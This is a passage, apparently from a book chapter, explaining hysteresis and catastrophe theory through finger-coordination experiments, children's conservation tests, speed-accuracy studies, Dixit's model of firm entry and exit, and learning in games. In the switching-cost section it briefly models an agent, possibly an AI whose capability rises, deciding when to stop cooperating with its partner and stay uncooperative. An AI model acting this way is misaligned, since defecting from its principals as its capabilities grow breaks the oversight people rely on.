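In a laboratory, experimenters can raise a condition, lower it again and compare the two thresholds at which behavior changes, something Zeeman never did. Their clearest result comes from people moving their fingers.

### Two fingers

A person pointing both index fingers forward can easily swing them from side to side in two patterns. In alternation, the fingers move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. One moves toward the midline of the body as the other moves away, so the matching muscles of the two hands contract in turn. In the other pattern, the fingers swing in and out as mirror images, and the matching muscles contract at the same time. Researchers regard this second pattern as moving together, although the fingers travel in opposite directions.

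In experiments published in 1981 and 1984, the neuroscientist Scott Kelso had people move their fingers in alternation and gradually speed up. *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements* (Haken, Kelso and Bunz, 1985) reports that beyond a critical frequency, people abruptly switched to moving their fingers together, and continued to do so when they slowed down again. People who began by moving their fingers together did not switch.

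The critical frequency differed from person to person. Kelso found that it was about 1.33 times each person's comfortable rate, and that friction on the moving hands lowered both rates but did not change their ratio.

The state variable in the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model is the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers move together and π, or half a cycle, when they alternate. The potential is

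V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ,

where a and b are positive and have nothing to do with the a and b of the cusp. The first term has a valley at 0 and a hilltop at π. The second has equally deep valleys at both. The model assumes that b/a falls as the movement gets faster, so the support for alternation weakens.

Downhill motion on this potential follows dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ. Since sin 2φ = 2 sin φ cos φ, this equals −sin φ (a + 4b cos φ). It is zero at φ = 0 and φ = π, and also, if 4b is greater than a, at the two angles where cos φ = −a/4b. The valleys are the points among these where the second derivative of the potential, a cos φ + 4b cos 2φ, is positive. At φ = 0 it equals a + 4b, which is always positive, so moving together is stable at every speed. At φ = π it equals 4b − a, so alternation is stable only while b/a exceeds 1/4. The other two points are the hilltops between the valleys.

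With a set to 1, the landscape changes as follows.

| b/a | Distance from alternation to the nearest hilltop | Height of the hill, from alternation | Height of the hill, from moving together | Recovery time in alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76° | 1.13 | 3.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 34° | 0.02 | 2.02 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0° | 0 | 2 | no recovery |

As the fingers speed up, the two hilltops on either side of the valley at π, which represents alternation, move toward its lowest point and merge with it in a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation. Slowing down reopens this valley, but by then the person is in the other valley, which never disappeared. A hill at least 2 high separates the two, so slowing down doesn't force a return to alternation.

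The result meets the definition of hysteresis, because at the same slow speed a person can settle into either pattern, depending on what came before. Changing the speed alone cannot reverse the switch, since no speed makes moving together unstable. People can deliberately resume alternation, but only at speeds where the valley for alternation exists, and the model does not include that decision.

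The finger experiments fit the delay convention for when a system jumps much better than the Maxwell convention. The valley at 0 is deeper than the valley at π by 2a at every speed, so people would never alternate their fingers if they always occupied the deepest valley, as the Maxwell convention requires. But people can alternate comfortably at low speeds.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose the potential to reproduce the switch, so the switch itself is weak evidence for it. Better evidence comes from what the potential predicts just before the switch. As b/a approaches 1/4, the valley flattens, so a person should take longer to get back into rhythm after a small nudge, and the relative phase should fluctuate more. *Movement Coordination* (2009), an encyclopedia article, says that abrupt transitions come with both effects and that experimenters can look for them. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution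 of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, likewise describe enhanced fluctuations as people go from two stable patterns to one. The potential also has some independent support, because one can derive it from the equations of two coupled oscillators.

Researchers have extended the model to an arm moving with a leg and to a limb moving with a metronome. Such pairs are a useful check because a pitchfork requires exact symmetry, and an arm and a leg have different natural tempos. If the difference adds a constant 0.1 to dφ/dt, with a still at 1, alternation ends in a fold when b/a is about 0.34. By then the phase has drifted about 24 degrees from exact alternation. The jump therefore still occurs without exact symmetry, but at a lower speed than for two matched fingers.

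Practice also changes which movement patterns are stable. Zanone and Kelso had people practice moving their fingers a quarter of a cycle apart. The pattern was hard to hold at first but became stable. An experimenter who spread the upward and downward sweeps over several days of practice might therefore mistake learning for hysteresis.

### Eight signs of a cusp

Psychologists seldom have an equation like the one for finger movements. Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar, developmental psychologists at Amsterdam, looked for a method that did not need one. In *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (1992), they agreed with the critics of the 1970s that the weak point of Zeeman's models was the lack of experimental evidence, but argued that such models could be tested. A researcher can look for the traces a cusp should leave in behavior without writing down a potential. The physicist Robert Gilmore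 had derived eight of these traces in 1981 and called them catastrophe flags.

The list contains Zeeman's five properties and adds three: rising variance, stronger reactions to disturbance, and slower recovery from it. These three can appear before the system enters the region with two valleys, so they can give warning of a jump. Each of the eight can also have other causes.

| Sign | What the experimenter sees | Another possible cause |
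|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A large change in behavior after a small change in conditions | A steep but smooth rise, measured too rarely |
| Two modes | Scores pile up around two values | Two kinds of people |
| Empty middle | Hardly anyone stays at intermediate values | Everyone passes through the middle quickly |
| Hysteresis | The switch back comes at a different value | A slow response, or learning during the test |
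| Divergence | Nearly identical starting points lead to distant outcomes | A difference that nobody measured |
| Rising variance | Behavior becomes more erratic near the change | Guessing, or a steep response to noise |
| Stronger reaction | A small disturbance has a large effect | A steep response |
| Slower recovery | The effect of a disturbance takes longer to fade | An approaching change that is gradual |

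In a later chapter, *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1995) ranked the signs by strength. They considered a sudden jump and two modes necessary for a cusp but not sufficient, since a continuous acceleration can produce both. They considered rising variance, hysteresis and divergence unique to catastrophe models, and thought the same was probably true of the two signs involving disturbances.

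That ranking overrates the signs of instability. In the cusp equation from the worked example, x³ − bx − a = 0, with b at −0.1, there is one valley at every value of a, so there is never a jump. But the recovery time still rises from about 0.34 at a = 1 to 10 at a = 0, and the effect of random disturbances grows accordingly. Slower recovery and rising variance show that a valley has flattened, which can happen without the valley disappearing. Hysteresis and divergence are more informative, but an experimenter can test for them only by controlling the conditions.

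### Children and the taller glass

Van der Maas and Molenaar applied the signs to a problem in developmental psychology. An adult shows a child two identical glasses holding equal amounts of liquid, then pours one into a narrower glass, where the liquid stands higher. Young children say the narrower glass now has more. Older children understand that pouring leaves the amount unchanged, a principle psychologists call conservation. Jean Piaget held that children reach this understanding in a stage transition, a reorganization of thought rather than a steady improvement.

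Children who judge by height score below chance because the test is designed to mislead them. The two psychologists therefore proposed a cusp model with two conflicting controls, how misleading the display looks and the child's cognitive capacity, which play roles much like rage and fear in Zeeman's dog model. When both are low the child guesses, and when both are high the child may either be misled by the display or recognize that it is misleading.

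Van der Maas and Molenaar's earliest evidence came from data Peter Bentler published in 1970 on 560 children aged four to eight. The scores formed two clear peaks with few children in between. Bentler took this as evidence against Piaget, because he expected a third peak for children in transition. Van der Maas and Molenaar pointed out that a cusp has no third stable state, so children in transition should score near one of the two peaks.

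A group's test scores can have two peaks even if every child changes smoothly. Suppose children begin to understand conservation at ages spread evenly over three years, and each takes three months to progress gradually from failing to passing. A researcher who tests a group in the middle of this age range will find only about one child in twelve partway through. The other eleven will score at one end of the scale or the other, although no child has had two stable states.

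To see the change in individuals, the researchers followed 101 children aged 6.2 to 10.6 years. They put a computer in each of four classrooms and had the children take a conservation test eleven times over seven months. In an earlier trial with 94 children, the computerized test had given the same result as the usual interview for 79 of them.

Over the seven months, 42 children never understood conservation and 20 understood it throughout. Another 31 used both kinds of reasoning at some point, and 8 mostly guessed or followed irrelevant strategies. Twenty-four of the 31 improved sharply between two sessions about three weeks apart. One child changed during a pause of roughly 30 seconds between two parts of the same test.

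The researchers aligned these 24 records so that every child's improvement fell at the same point, then compared a step with a steady trend. Together the two explained 88 percent of the variance, but the trend's contribution was not significant. The comparison favored the step because the researchers had chosen children who improved sharply and aligned the records on that improvement. The speed of the change is better evidence, but it is not decisive because, as van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge, a continuous acceleration could take place within three weeks.

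Their search for rising variance had mixed results. Children in transition gave inconsistent answers, but the guessers gave more. Switching back and forth between strategies did not distinguish the transitional group either. The group did stand out in its use of one unusual strategy, answering "equal" to every problem, even when the amounts differed. Transitional children accounted for 15 of the 27 uses, when an even spread would give about eight, and seven of them used it just before they began to answer correctly. They seem to have been overextending a new discovery. That is interesting for Piaget's theory, but it is very different from the growing variability that the finger model implies.

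### Rolling the clay out and back

Hysteresis in development is hard to test because a child's age can't be reversed, so the experimenters varied how misleading the display was instead. They rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 centimeters long, shortened it through the same lengths, and asked the children at each step whether it weighed the same as an untouched ball.

Of 65 children, 43 answered correctly throughout, and four gave the same wrong answer every time. Among the remaining 18, one child said the ball was heavier when the sausage was 10 or 20 centimeters long, but switched to the sausage at 40 and 80. As the sausage was shortened again, the child still called it heavier at 40 and 20, and returned to the ball only at 10. The delay convention predicts this pattern. Another child answered correctly until the sausage reached 80 centimeters, then called the ball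 heavier, still did so at 40, and returned to the correct answer at 20.

Van der Maas and Molenaar found eleven patterns that they could interpret as hysteresis or as a single jump, but they called the results inconclusive. Counting the possible patterns supports their caution. With four lengths, a child can change answers at three points as the length increases and at three as it decreases, which makes nine combinations. In three of them the upward switch comes at a greater length than the downward switch, as in hysteresis. In three the switches come at the same length, as the Maxwell convention requires, and in the other three their order is reversed. A child who changed answers at random points would therefore appear to show hysteresis a third of the time. When the first child was tested again, the switches came in the reversed order.

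No plain cusp produces a reversed loop under either convention, but reversed loops do occur in experiments on grasping. Researchers present objects in order of increasing and then decreasing size, and note when people switch between using one hand and two. When people pick the objects up, they usually switch to two hands at a larger size than the one at which they switch back. With other ways of responding, the order can reverse. In models that reproduce both results, the landscape adapts while the person responds. If something similar happens when children judge clay, a loop in either direction may reflect adaptation during the test more than two stable ways of thinking.

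The team also ran a computer version with liquids on 80 of the children they had followed over the seven months. Four showed a hysteresis pattern and two a single jump. Only three of these six belonged to the transitional group, where the model predicts the effect. One of the three had failed every conservation test until then and passed every one afterward, so the test for hysteresis may have triggered this child's change.

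Piaget's own interviews included a more direct way to look for a second valley. After the child answered, the interviewer argued for the opposite answer, which in landscape terms is a push over the hill. If there is another valley, the child should stay there; otherwise, the child should return to the first answer. A weakness of this test is that a child may also give in to be polite.

In the balance scale task, children predict which side of a beam will go down. Brenda Jansen and van der Maas reached a firmer conclusion about this task in 2001: the change from considering only weight to also considering distance when the weights are equal is a bifurcation.

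### Guessing or deciding

Adults in a reaction-time experiment are much easier to study than children learning about liquids, because the experimenter can change the adults' incentives in either direction within minutes. People who hurry make more mistakes, and most theories treat this tradeoff between speed and accuracy as continuous. In evidence accumulation models, each possible answer has a counter that rises as evidence comes in, and the first counter to reach a threshold determines the response. Lowering the threshold makes answers faster but less accurate. Since the threshold can take any value, people should be able to hold their accuracy anywhere between chance and nearly 100 percent.

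Dutilh and colleagues (2011), in *A phase transition model for the speed-accuracy trade-off in response time experiments*, proposed that people have two modes, one in which they look at the stimulus and decide, and another in which they guess. The idea of fast guesses goes back to the 1960s, but an older model of this kind doesn't explain why people would resist switching between modes. The new model predicts that they will, an idea it takes from catastrophe theory.

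Participants decided whether a string of letters was a word. In one experiment, the researchers gradually changed the reward for speed relative to accuracy, and the switches between guessing and deciding showed hysteresis. In another, participants had to respond in a way that was between guessing and accurate responding. Their response times formed two clusters, as they would if people could not settle in the middle and alternated between the two modes. A standard accumulation model, in which the threshold can move to an intermediate value, does not predict these two clusters.

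Two clusters could also come from a person who freely mixes two strategies. If guesses have the response-time curve g(t) and decisions the curve h(t), then a person who guesses a share p of the time has the curve p·g(t) + (1 − p)·h(t). Where g and h cross, the mixture's value does not depend on p, so the curves for all reward levels should pass through that point. Finding such a common point would support the existence of two modes but would not show whether people get stuck in them.

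Visser and Speekenbrink (2023), in *Speed accuracy trade-off*, teach the analysis with data from the same kind of task, a sequence of 439 trials by a single participant. They use a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the person is in one of two unobserved states on each trial and may switch before the next, with a probability that can depend on the current reward. Using one person's sequence of trials avoids the problem with Bentler's 560 children, because both modes then come from the same person.

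In the same model, a loop can depend on how fast the rewards change. Suppose that at some middle level of reward a person has a 2 percent chance per trial of switching, in either direction. The influence of the starting mode is then multiplied by 0.96 on every trial, so 44 percent of it is left after 20 trials and almost none after 200. A sweep that passes through the middle levels in 20 trials would produce a clear loop, but one that stays at each level for 200 trials would not. By the strict definition, this person has no hysteresis. People who are slow to notice that the rewards have changed would also produce a loop that disappears when each level lasts long enough. Still, the experiment shows that a mode can outlast the incentives that favor it, at least on the time scale of a session.

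In *Hidden Markov Models of Evidence Accumulation in Speeded Decision Tasks*, Kucharský, Tran and colleagues (2021) suggest a compromise between the continuous and two-mode views, in which people may jump between guessing and deciding but still trade speed for accuracy gradually within each mode. Earlier hidden Markov models could not represent this gradual trade-off because they treated speed and accuracy as independent within a mode. Kucharský and colleagues therefore used a simplified evidence accumulation model for each mode, checked that the method could recover known values from simulated data, and applied it to Dutilh's data.

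They present this as a proof of principle. It uses the same participants, so it is not a replication. The model also assumes two states, so its fit cannot show that there are two rather than one. An independent test would need new participants and long stretches at constant reward.

Other recent work shows that people are reluctant to guess. In one task, very fast and inaccurate responding paid best under three of four reward schemes, but participants generally stayed more accurate than was optimal. Some started responding very quickly only under the most extreme scheme. The valley for careful answering may be deep, or people may simply dislike making errors. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not gradually raise and then lower the rewards.

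### Fitting a cusp to data

Looking for signs one at a time leaves open how well a whole cusp fits. The statistician Loren Cobb made this testable by adding noise to the ball in the landscape. A ball that rolls downhill while random disturbances of constant strength jostle it will, in the long run, spend most of its time in the deep places. With a suitable choice of units, the probability of finding it at x is proportional to

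exp(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4),

which is the cusp potential turned upside down and exponentiated. With b = 3 and a = 0, this curve has two equal peaks, each about 9.5 times as high as the dip between them. At a = 1 the right-hand peak is about 31 times as high as the left-hand one.

To fit this stochastic cusp, a researcher makes a and b weighted sums of measured quantities, such as tension and alienation in a prison, and uses a computer to find the weights that make the data most probable. Raoul Grasman, van der Maas and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published a package for this in the statistical language R in 2009. It also fits a straight line and a smooth S-shaped curve to the same data. The researcher has some ground for preferring the cusp if it fits better than both, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and if a fair share of the cases fall in the region with two valleys.

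Van der Maas and Molenaar warn about a regression technique by Stephen Guastello whose fit, according to its critics, improves as the measurements get worse. This is probably because it predicts the change in a score from the score's starting value. An error in the starting value then appears on both sides of the equation and creates a false relationship. The program GEMCAT needs a special penalty to stop it from counting points on the unstable middle sheet as successes.

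Cobb's approach avoids these faults, but his formula cannot represent hysteresis because it gives the long-run distribution, which depends only on the current values of a and b. In the worked example, a ball that has come from the left is still in the left-hand valley at a = 1 under the delay convention, yet the formula puts it on the right almost all the time. The stochastic cusp is thus a smoothed version of the Maxwell convention, and even an excellent fit is no evidence that a change in behavior will be hard to reverse.

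The share of variance explained can also mislead. One method takes the valley nearer to the observed value as the model's prediction. Suppose people are equally likely to settle near 1.73 or −1.73, with a scatter of 0.3 around each. The measured conditions don't help predict which side anyone will be on, but the cusp still appears to explain 97 percent of the variance, because the method uses each observed value to choose the prediction.

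These statistics also cannot show, from differences between people alone, that any one person has two stable states. Hand preference scores have two peaks, since most people are strongly right-handed, a minority are strongly left-handed and few are in between. A cusp density would fit these scores fairly well, but this is not evidence that slightly more pressure would make a right-hander switch suddenly and lastingly to the left hand.

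## Firms that enter and do not leave

The people who kept guessing after the rewards had shifted toward accuracy may have been making a mistake. Economists have studied whether an agent that makes no mistakes could also fail to go back. They have worked mainly on firms, and found that a firm can be right to stay in a market at a price that would never have led it to enter.

### Choice without memory

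Let c stand for an agent's present circumstances, and let U(x, c) be the value of taking option x in those circumstances. An agent that chooses well picks the x with the highest U(x, c). This rule does not depend on the past, so if c rises and later returns to an earlier value, the agent ranks the options as it did before and picks the same one. The only exception is a tie, where the agent might keep whatever it already has, but ties normally occur only at isolated values of c.

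The choice can still jump. If option 1 is worth c − 10 more than option 0, the agent switches to option 1 as c rises through 10 and back as c falls through 10. This is the Maxwell convention, with the highest value in place of the deepest valley. The argument does not apply to the government in Zeeman's war model, because that government considers only small changes of policy.

If an agent's present choice has no effect on its later options, planning ahead makes no difference, because the best plan is to take the best option at each moment. An agent that chooses well can therefore show hysteresis only if its present choice changes something that matters to its later choices.

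### A cost of switching

The simplest example is a cost of changing course. Suppose an agent can either cooperate with a partner or act uncooperatively, and that acting uncooperatively gains it a total of c − 10 over the remaining horizon. The control parameter c could be anything that makes breaking the arrangement more rewarding, such as a rival's offer or, for an AI, its own capability. The agent expects c to stay constant.

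If switching costs 3 in each direction, the agent stops cooperating when c − 10 exceeds 3, that is, when c rises above 13. Returning to cooperation gains it 10 − c, so it switches back only when that gain exceeds 3, that is, when c falls below 7. Between 7 and 13, it keeps doing whatever it was already doing.

| Cost of leaving cooperation | Cost of returning | Leaves at c = | Returns at c = |
|---|---|---|---|
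| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | cannot return | 13 | never |

The width of the loop is the sum of the two costs, however that sum is split between them. In the last row, varying c cannot reverse the change.

An agent with little time left is also harder to move in either direction, because it pays the cost once but collects the gain over time. If half the horizon has gone and the gain has shrunk to (c − 10)/2, the same costs of 3 put the thresholds at 16 and 4.

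### Why uncertainty widens the gap

The agent in this example expects c to stay constant. Prices rarely do, and the economist Avinash Dixit worked out what a firm should do when they fluctuate. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989), a firm enters a market by paying a sunk cost, which it cannot recover by leaving, and the price of its product follows a random walk.

Uncertainty about future prices can make it better for a firm to wait, even when entering now would be profitable. Suppose entering costs 1, producing costs 1 a year, the interest rate is 10 percent and the price is now 1.2. If the price will stay at 1.2 forever, entering now is worth 1.2 after the entry cost and entering a year later is worth only about 1.09, so the firm should enter now. Now suppose that next year the price will move to either 1.6 or 0.8, with equal chances, and stay there, so the average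 price is still 1.2. Entering now is worth 2.2, because the firm can leave for free if the price drops. But waiting a year is worth about 2.55, because the firm then pays the entry cost only if the price goes up.

The same reasoning keeps a firm in business while it is losing money. Suppose the price is 0.9 and is equally likely to move to 1.3 or 0.5 next year. Staying for the year loses 0.1, but a firm that leaves might have to pay 1 to come back, an expected cost of about 0.45 today. The firm should stay, although it should leave at once if the price were certain to remain at 0.9.

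In Dixit's full model, the uncertainty never ends. Let w be the variable cost of production, k the cost of entering, l the cost of leaving and ρ the interest rate. If the current price is certain to last, the firm should enter when it exceeds w + ρk, which covers production and the interest on the entry cost, and leave when it falls below w − ρl. Under uncertainty, the price that triggers entry, P_H, is above w + ρk, and the price that triggers exit, P_L, is below w − ρl.

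To find the prices at which firms enter and leave, Dixit treats an idle firm and an active firm as two assets, each of which includes the right to turn into the other at a cost. Suppose the output price P has no trend and its yearly percentage changes have standard deviation σ. An idle firm is then worth AP^β, the value of its right to enter. An active firm is worth P/ρ − w/ρ + BP^(−α), where the first two terms are the value of producing forever and the last is the value of its right to leave. The exponents β and −α are the two solutions z of σ²z(z − 1)/2 = ρ.

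That leaves four unknowns: A, B, P_H and P_L. At P_H the active firm must be worth k more than the idle one, and at P_L it must be worth l less. At both prices the two value curves must also have the same slope, because otherwise the firm could do better by moving the trigger slightly. These four conditions determine the four unknowns, which have to be found numerically.

With w = 1, l = 0 and an interest rate of 2.5 percent, the equations give the following triggers.

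| Yearly fluctuation in price (σ) | Entry cost (k) | Enters at | Leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 4 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.17 | 0.87 |

In the third row, a firm that has never entered stays out at a price of 1.4, although entering would be profitable on average. The firm enters if the price rises to 1.5. If the price then falls to 0.8, the firm stays, losing a fifth of its production costs. Leaving is free in this example, so the firm stays only because it would have to pay 4 to return.

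The last row shows why Dixit found hysteresis significant even with small sunk costs. When the entry cost is cut to a tenth, the interest on it is only 1 percent of production costs, but the gap between the triggers is still 0.30, compared with 0.70 before. For small entry costs, the gap is roughly proportional to the cube root of the cost, so halving the gap requires cutting the cost to about an eighth.

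Random fluctuations widen the firm's hysteresis loop, whereas they narrow the loop of the ball in the landscape. A firm that expects fluctuations has a reason to wait, because a move it makes today may look wrong next year.

### Do firms behave this way?

In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit tried to explain two observations that standard investment theory does not. Firms wait until the price is well above their long-run average cost before they invest, and they operate at a loss for long periods before they leave. His theory accounts for both, but so would caution about entering and stubbornness about leaving, so more specific evidence is needed to support it.

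Gold mines are a good test of the theory because they all sell at a public price. Moel and Tufano, in *When are real options exercised?*, tracked the yearly opening and closing decisions of 285 developed North American mines from 1988 to 1997. Whether a mine was open depended on the level and volatility of the gold price, the interest rate, and the mine's own costs and reserves, largely as the theory predicts. They also report "strong evidence of hysteresis". In the published version, Moel (2002) adds that the decision to close a mine was related to firm-specific managerial factors, which the theory leaves out.

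Most of the other evidence concerns exporting, where the sunk cost is what a firm spends to find foreign customers and set up distribution. In *New Exporter Dynamics*, Ruhl and Willis (2014) followed 1,914 Colombian plants over 11 years. About a quarter exported in a typical year, and a plant that exported in one year had an 89 percent chance of exporting in the next.

That persistence does not establish hysteresis. Suppose a quarter of all plants have a 95 percent chance of exporting in any year and the rest have a 2 percent chance, regardless of what they did the year before. About a quarter of plants will export each year, and 89 percent of those will export again the next year. The children's test scores raised the same problem. The order of exporting years within a plant's history is better evidence. If sunk costs matter, a plant that exports in three years out of seven should tend to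 do so in three consecutive years. If past exporting has no effect, those years should be scattered.

Roberts and Tybout (1997), in *The Decision to Export in Colombia*, built a model to separate these two explanations. After allowing for differences between plants, they found that sunk costs were significant and that having exported before raised the probability of exporting by as much as 60 percentage points. The effect faded fairly quickly once a plant stopped exporting.

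Ruhl and Willis then found a problem with the standard model. If a plant enters only when the price is well above its costs, new exporters should be the least likely to leave. In the Colombian data, only 63 percent of new exporters were still exporting a year later, and the survival rate took about three years to level off. New exporters also started small, selling about 6 percent of their output abroad in the first year and about 13 percent four years later. When Ruhl and Willis changed the model to fit these facts, the entry cost needed to explain the data was a third as large. A smaller entry cost weakens hysteresis less than proportionally. In the worked example, cutting the entry cost of 4 by two-thirds narrows the gap between the triggers by about 35 percent.

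A rival explanation fits the early departures better. A firm may not know how well its product will sell abroad until it tries. Firms that do badly soon leave, while those that learn their product sells well stay and expand. According to Timoshenko (2015), in *Learning versus sunk costs explanations of export persistence*, this learning produces much the same patterns as sunk costs. Once she allowed for it in the Colombian data, sunk costs accounted for at most 40 percent of the persistence that earlier work had attributed to them. Learning dominated in industries whose products differ between makers, and sunk costs dominated where products are interchangeable, as one would expect if firms are uncertain whether foreigners will like their particular product.

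The evidence for Dixit's claim about uncertainty is weaker. Campa (2000), in *Exchange Rates and Trade*, found that sunk costs affected whether Spanish manufacturers exported, but that the effect was unrelated to exchange-rate uncertainty. Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mines and lowered the entry threshold for many of them, the opposite of Dixit's result. One possible reason is construction time. If a mine takes years to build, a company that waits for a high price will miss it, and the option to abandon the project limits the loss if the price falls.

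*Reverse Hysteresis* (Weeds, 1999) also describes a theoretical exception, in which a firm runs a research project whose outcome is unpredictable. The firm is slow to invest, as in Dixit's model, but it may abandon the project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while expected profits are still positive. Dixit's result that firms are slow to exit therefore applies only to a particular kind of investment.

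A country's total exports may respond smoothly even if every firm has a hysteresis loop, because firms have different triggers and those already in a market can change how much they sell. *Hysteresis in Exports*, which covers manufacturing exports from Germany, Japan and the United States, reports strong evidence of hysteresis only for Japan. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, found that peers' investment decisions were as important in explaining a firm's own decisions as volatility and the other variables in the standard theory. A firm that stays because its peers stay shows a different kind of persistence, which can arise without any sunk cost.

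These findings are good evidence that, under the same conditions, firms that have entered a market behave differently from firms that have not. It is unsettled how much of the difference comes from sunk costs, and the data do not consistently show that uncertainty increases the difference.

### What an agent carries forward

The philosopher Patrick Suppes remarked that almost nobody believes a past event can act directly on a present decision (Suppes, 1986, *Non-Markovian Causality in the Social Sciences with Some Theorems on Transitivity*). Something in the present must carry its effect. But he thought nobody can describe the current state of a person or a society accurately enough for this principle to be very useful, so a researcher may have to work with the history instead.

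Someone who knows only the price sees hysteresis in the behavior of Dixit's firm, while someone who also knows whether the firm is already in the market sees an ordinary best choice. The hysteresis is still real for anyone who controls only the price, because returning the price to its earlier level will not return the firm to its earlier state. What would reverse the change depends on what the firm has carried over from its past.

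A firm has a reason to stay in a market if it would have to pay the entry cost again to return. The money already spent is not itself a reason, and a firm that stays because of it is committing the sunk cost fallacy. If Dixit's firm had bought a permanent license for 4, it would still have waited for a high price before buying, but afterward it could have stopped and restarted freely whenever the price crossed 1, so the loop would have appeared only once. Refunding the entry cost to firms that leave, or waiving it for those that return, would also remove the reason to stay.

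An agent can also acquire assets, such as customers, skills or equipment, that make its new course more valuable than it was at the start. Assets contribute to hysteresis only if they are worth more on the new course than on the old one, so cash, which is equally useful on both, does not count. These assets can decay. *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* (Dumas, 1989) analyzes marketing capital that a firm loses when it does not use it, which makes firms slow both to enter and to leave. Roberts and Tybout's plants seem to have had assets of this kind, since those that had been out of the export market for a year could return more cheaply than newcomers could enter.

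Restoring the old conditions does not erase what an agent has learned. Suppose, in the example without switching costs, that acting uncooperatively gains the agent c − 10 but the agent believes it gains c − 14. As c rises, the agent first tries it at 14, discovers the true gain, and goes back at 10 when c falls. If c rises a second time, the agent switches at 10 in both directions. Repeating the cycle can therefore show what caused the loop, because a loop that comes from learning can disappear on the second round, while a switching cost that applies to every switch produces the same loop each time. A mistaken belief can also last indefinitely, because an agent that has given up an option on bad evidence gets no further evidence about it.

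Commitments, such as a contract with a penalty, are switching costs that an agent accepts on purpose or that others impose on it. In the example with switching costs of 3, suppose the agent has stopped cooperating and signs an agreement with a rival that would cost it 6 to break. It now returns to cooperation only when c falls below 1 instead of 7. But commitments often expire. If the agreement ends while c is at 5, the agent returns to cooperation that day, even though c has not changed.

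## Learning players in games

In Dixit's model, the firm stays in a market because it would have to pay the entry cost again if it left and came back. Players in a game can get stuck without that cost, because each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each gets 4. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0, and a player who defects gets d, whatever the other does. The control parameter d starts low and changes slowly.

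Each player expects the other to repeat its last move and picks the better reply. Defecting pays d whatever the other player does. While both cooperate, cooperating pays 4, so they continue until d rises above 4. Once both defect, cooperating alone would pay 0, so they keep defecting until d falls below 0. At d = 3 each would gain 1 if both returned to cooperation, and at d = 1 each would gain 3, but neither switches, because each expects the other to defect.

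Neither player is penalized for switching actions, but a lone cooperator gets 0, which discourages a return to cooperation. An outsider could narrow the hysteresis loop by raising that payoff. If it were 2.5, the players would return to cooperation as soon as d fell below 2.5.

The loop also depends on short-sighted players. If they could agree to switch together, they would return to cooperation whenever d was below 4, and there would be no loop. A patient player could also cooperate alone for one round and wait for the other to respond. At d = 1, this player loses 1 in that round and gains 3 in every later round. At d = 3, the player loses 3 and then gains 1 a round, and so comes out ahead only if more than three rounds remain afterward. The initial loss is larger if the other player needs several rounds of reassurance.

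Players may also be unsure what the other will do. Someone who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 4p from cooperating, and so cooperates if p is above d/4. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect therefore switches from cooperation to defection as d rises past 2. Game theorists call the outcome that two such players would reach "risk-dominant" and the outcome that pays everyone more "payoff-dominant." Between d = 2 and d = 4, mutual defection is risk-dominant and mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant. This conflict is typical of a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

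*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites a 1993 result by Kandori and colleagues that persistent small shocks can select the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. If the players in the worked game make occasional mistakes and d stays at each value for a very long time, they should therefore switch near d = 2 whether d is rising or falling. This is the Maxwell convention again, with mistakes as the random disturbances.

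### Players who explore

Learners sometimes try actions other than the one that has worked best so far, to find out whether any of them has become better. This is called exploration. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analyzes how exploration affects groups of learners.

They use a smooth version of Q-learning, a machine-learning method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and adjusts it after every new payoff. If x is the probability of choosing an action and u is what that action pays, then x changes at the proportional rate

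β(u − average u) − α(ln x − average ln x).

Each average is taken over the player's own actions, weighted by how often the player uses them. The first term makes actions with above-average payoffs more common. The second makes rare actions more common and common ones rarer, so the player keeps trying every action. The ratio δ = α/β is the exploration rate.

The two terms balance when each action's probability is proportional to exp(u/δ), so better actions are more likely but not certain. If one of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other, the player chooses it 62 percent of the time at δ = 2, 88 percent at δ = 0.5, and more than 99.9 percent at δ = 0.1. When every player's probabilities satisfy this formula, given what the others are doing, the players are in a quantal response equilibrium. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) credits the concept to McKelvey and Palfrey.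 As exploration goes to zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

Critics of Zeeman's models asked whether a potential existed, and Leonardos and Piliouras can supply one for many games. In a potential game, a player's gain from changing its action equals the change in a single function shared by all players, multiplied by a constant for that player. Adding δ times the entropy of each player's choices, a measure of how evenly they are spread, gives a quantity that rises until the learners settle into a quantal response equilibrium. The negative of this quantity is a potential in the sense of catastrophe theory. All coordination games with two players and two actions are potential games. For some games that are not, Leonardos and Piliouras found that the simulated behavior depended on how they divided time into steps.

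The simplest coordination game pays both players 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't, as when two drivers choose a side of the road. Let m be the lead of left over right, meaning the probability of left minus the probability of right. If the other driver's lead is m, left pays m more than right, and the exponential formula makes a driver's own lead tanh(m/(2δ)), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In equilibrium the two leads must be equal, so

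m = tanh(m/(2δ)).

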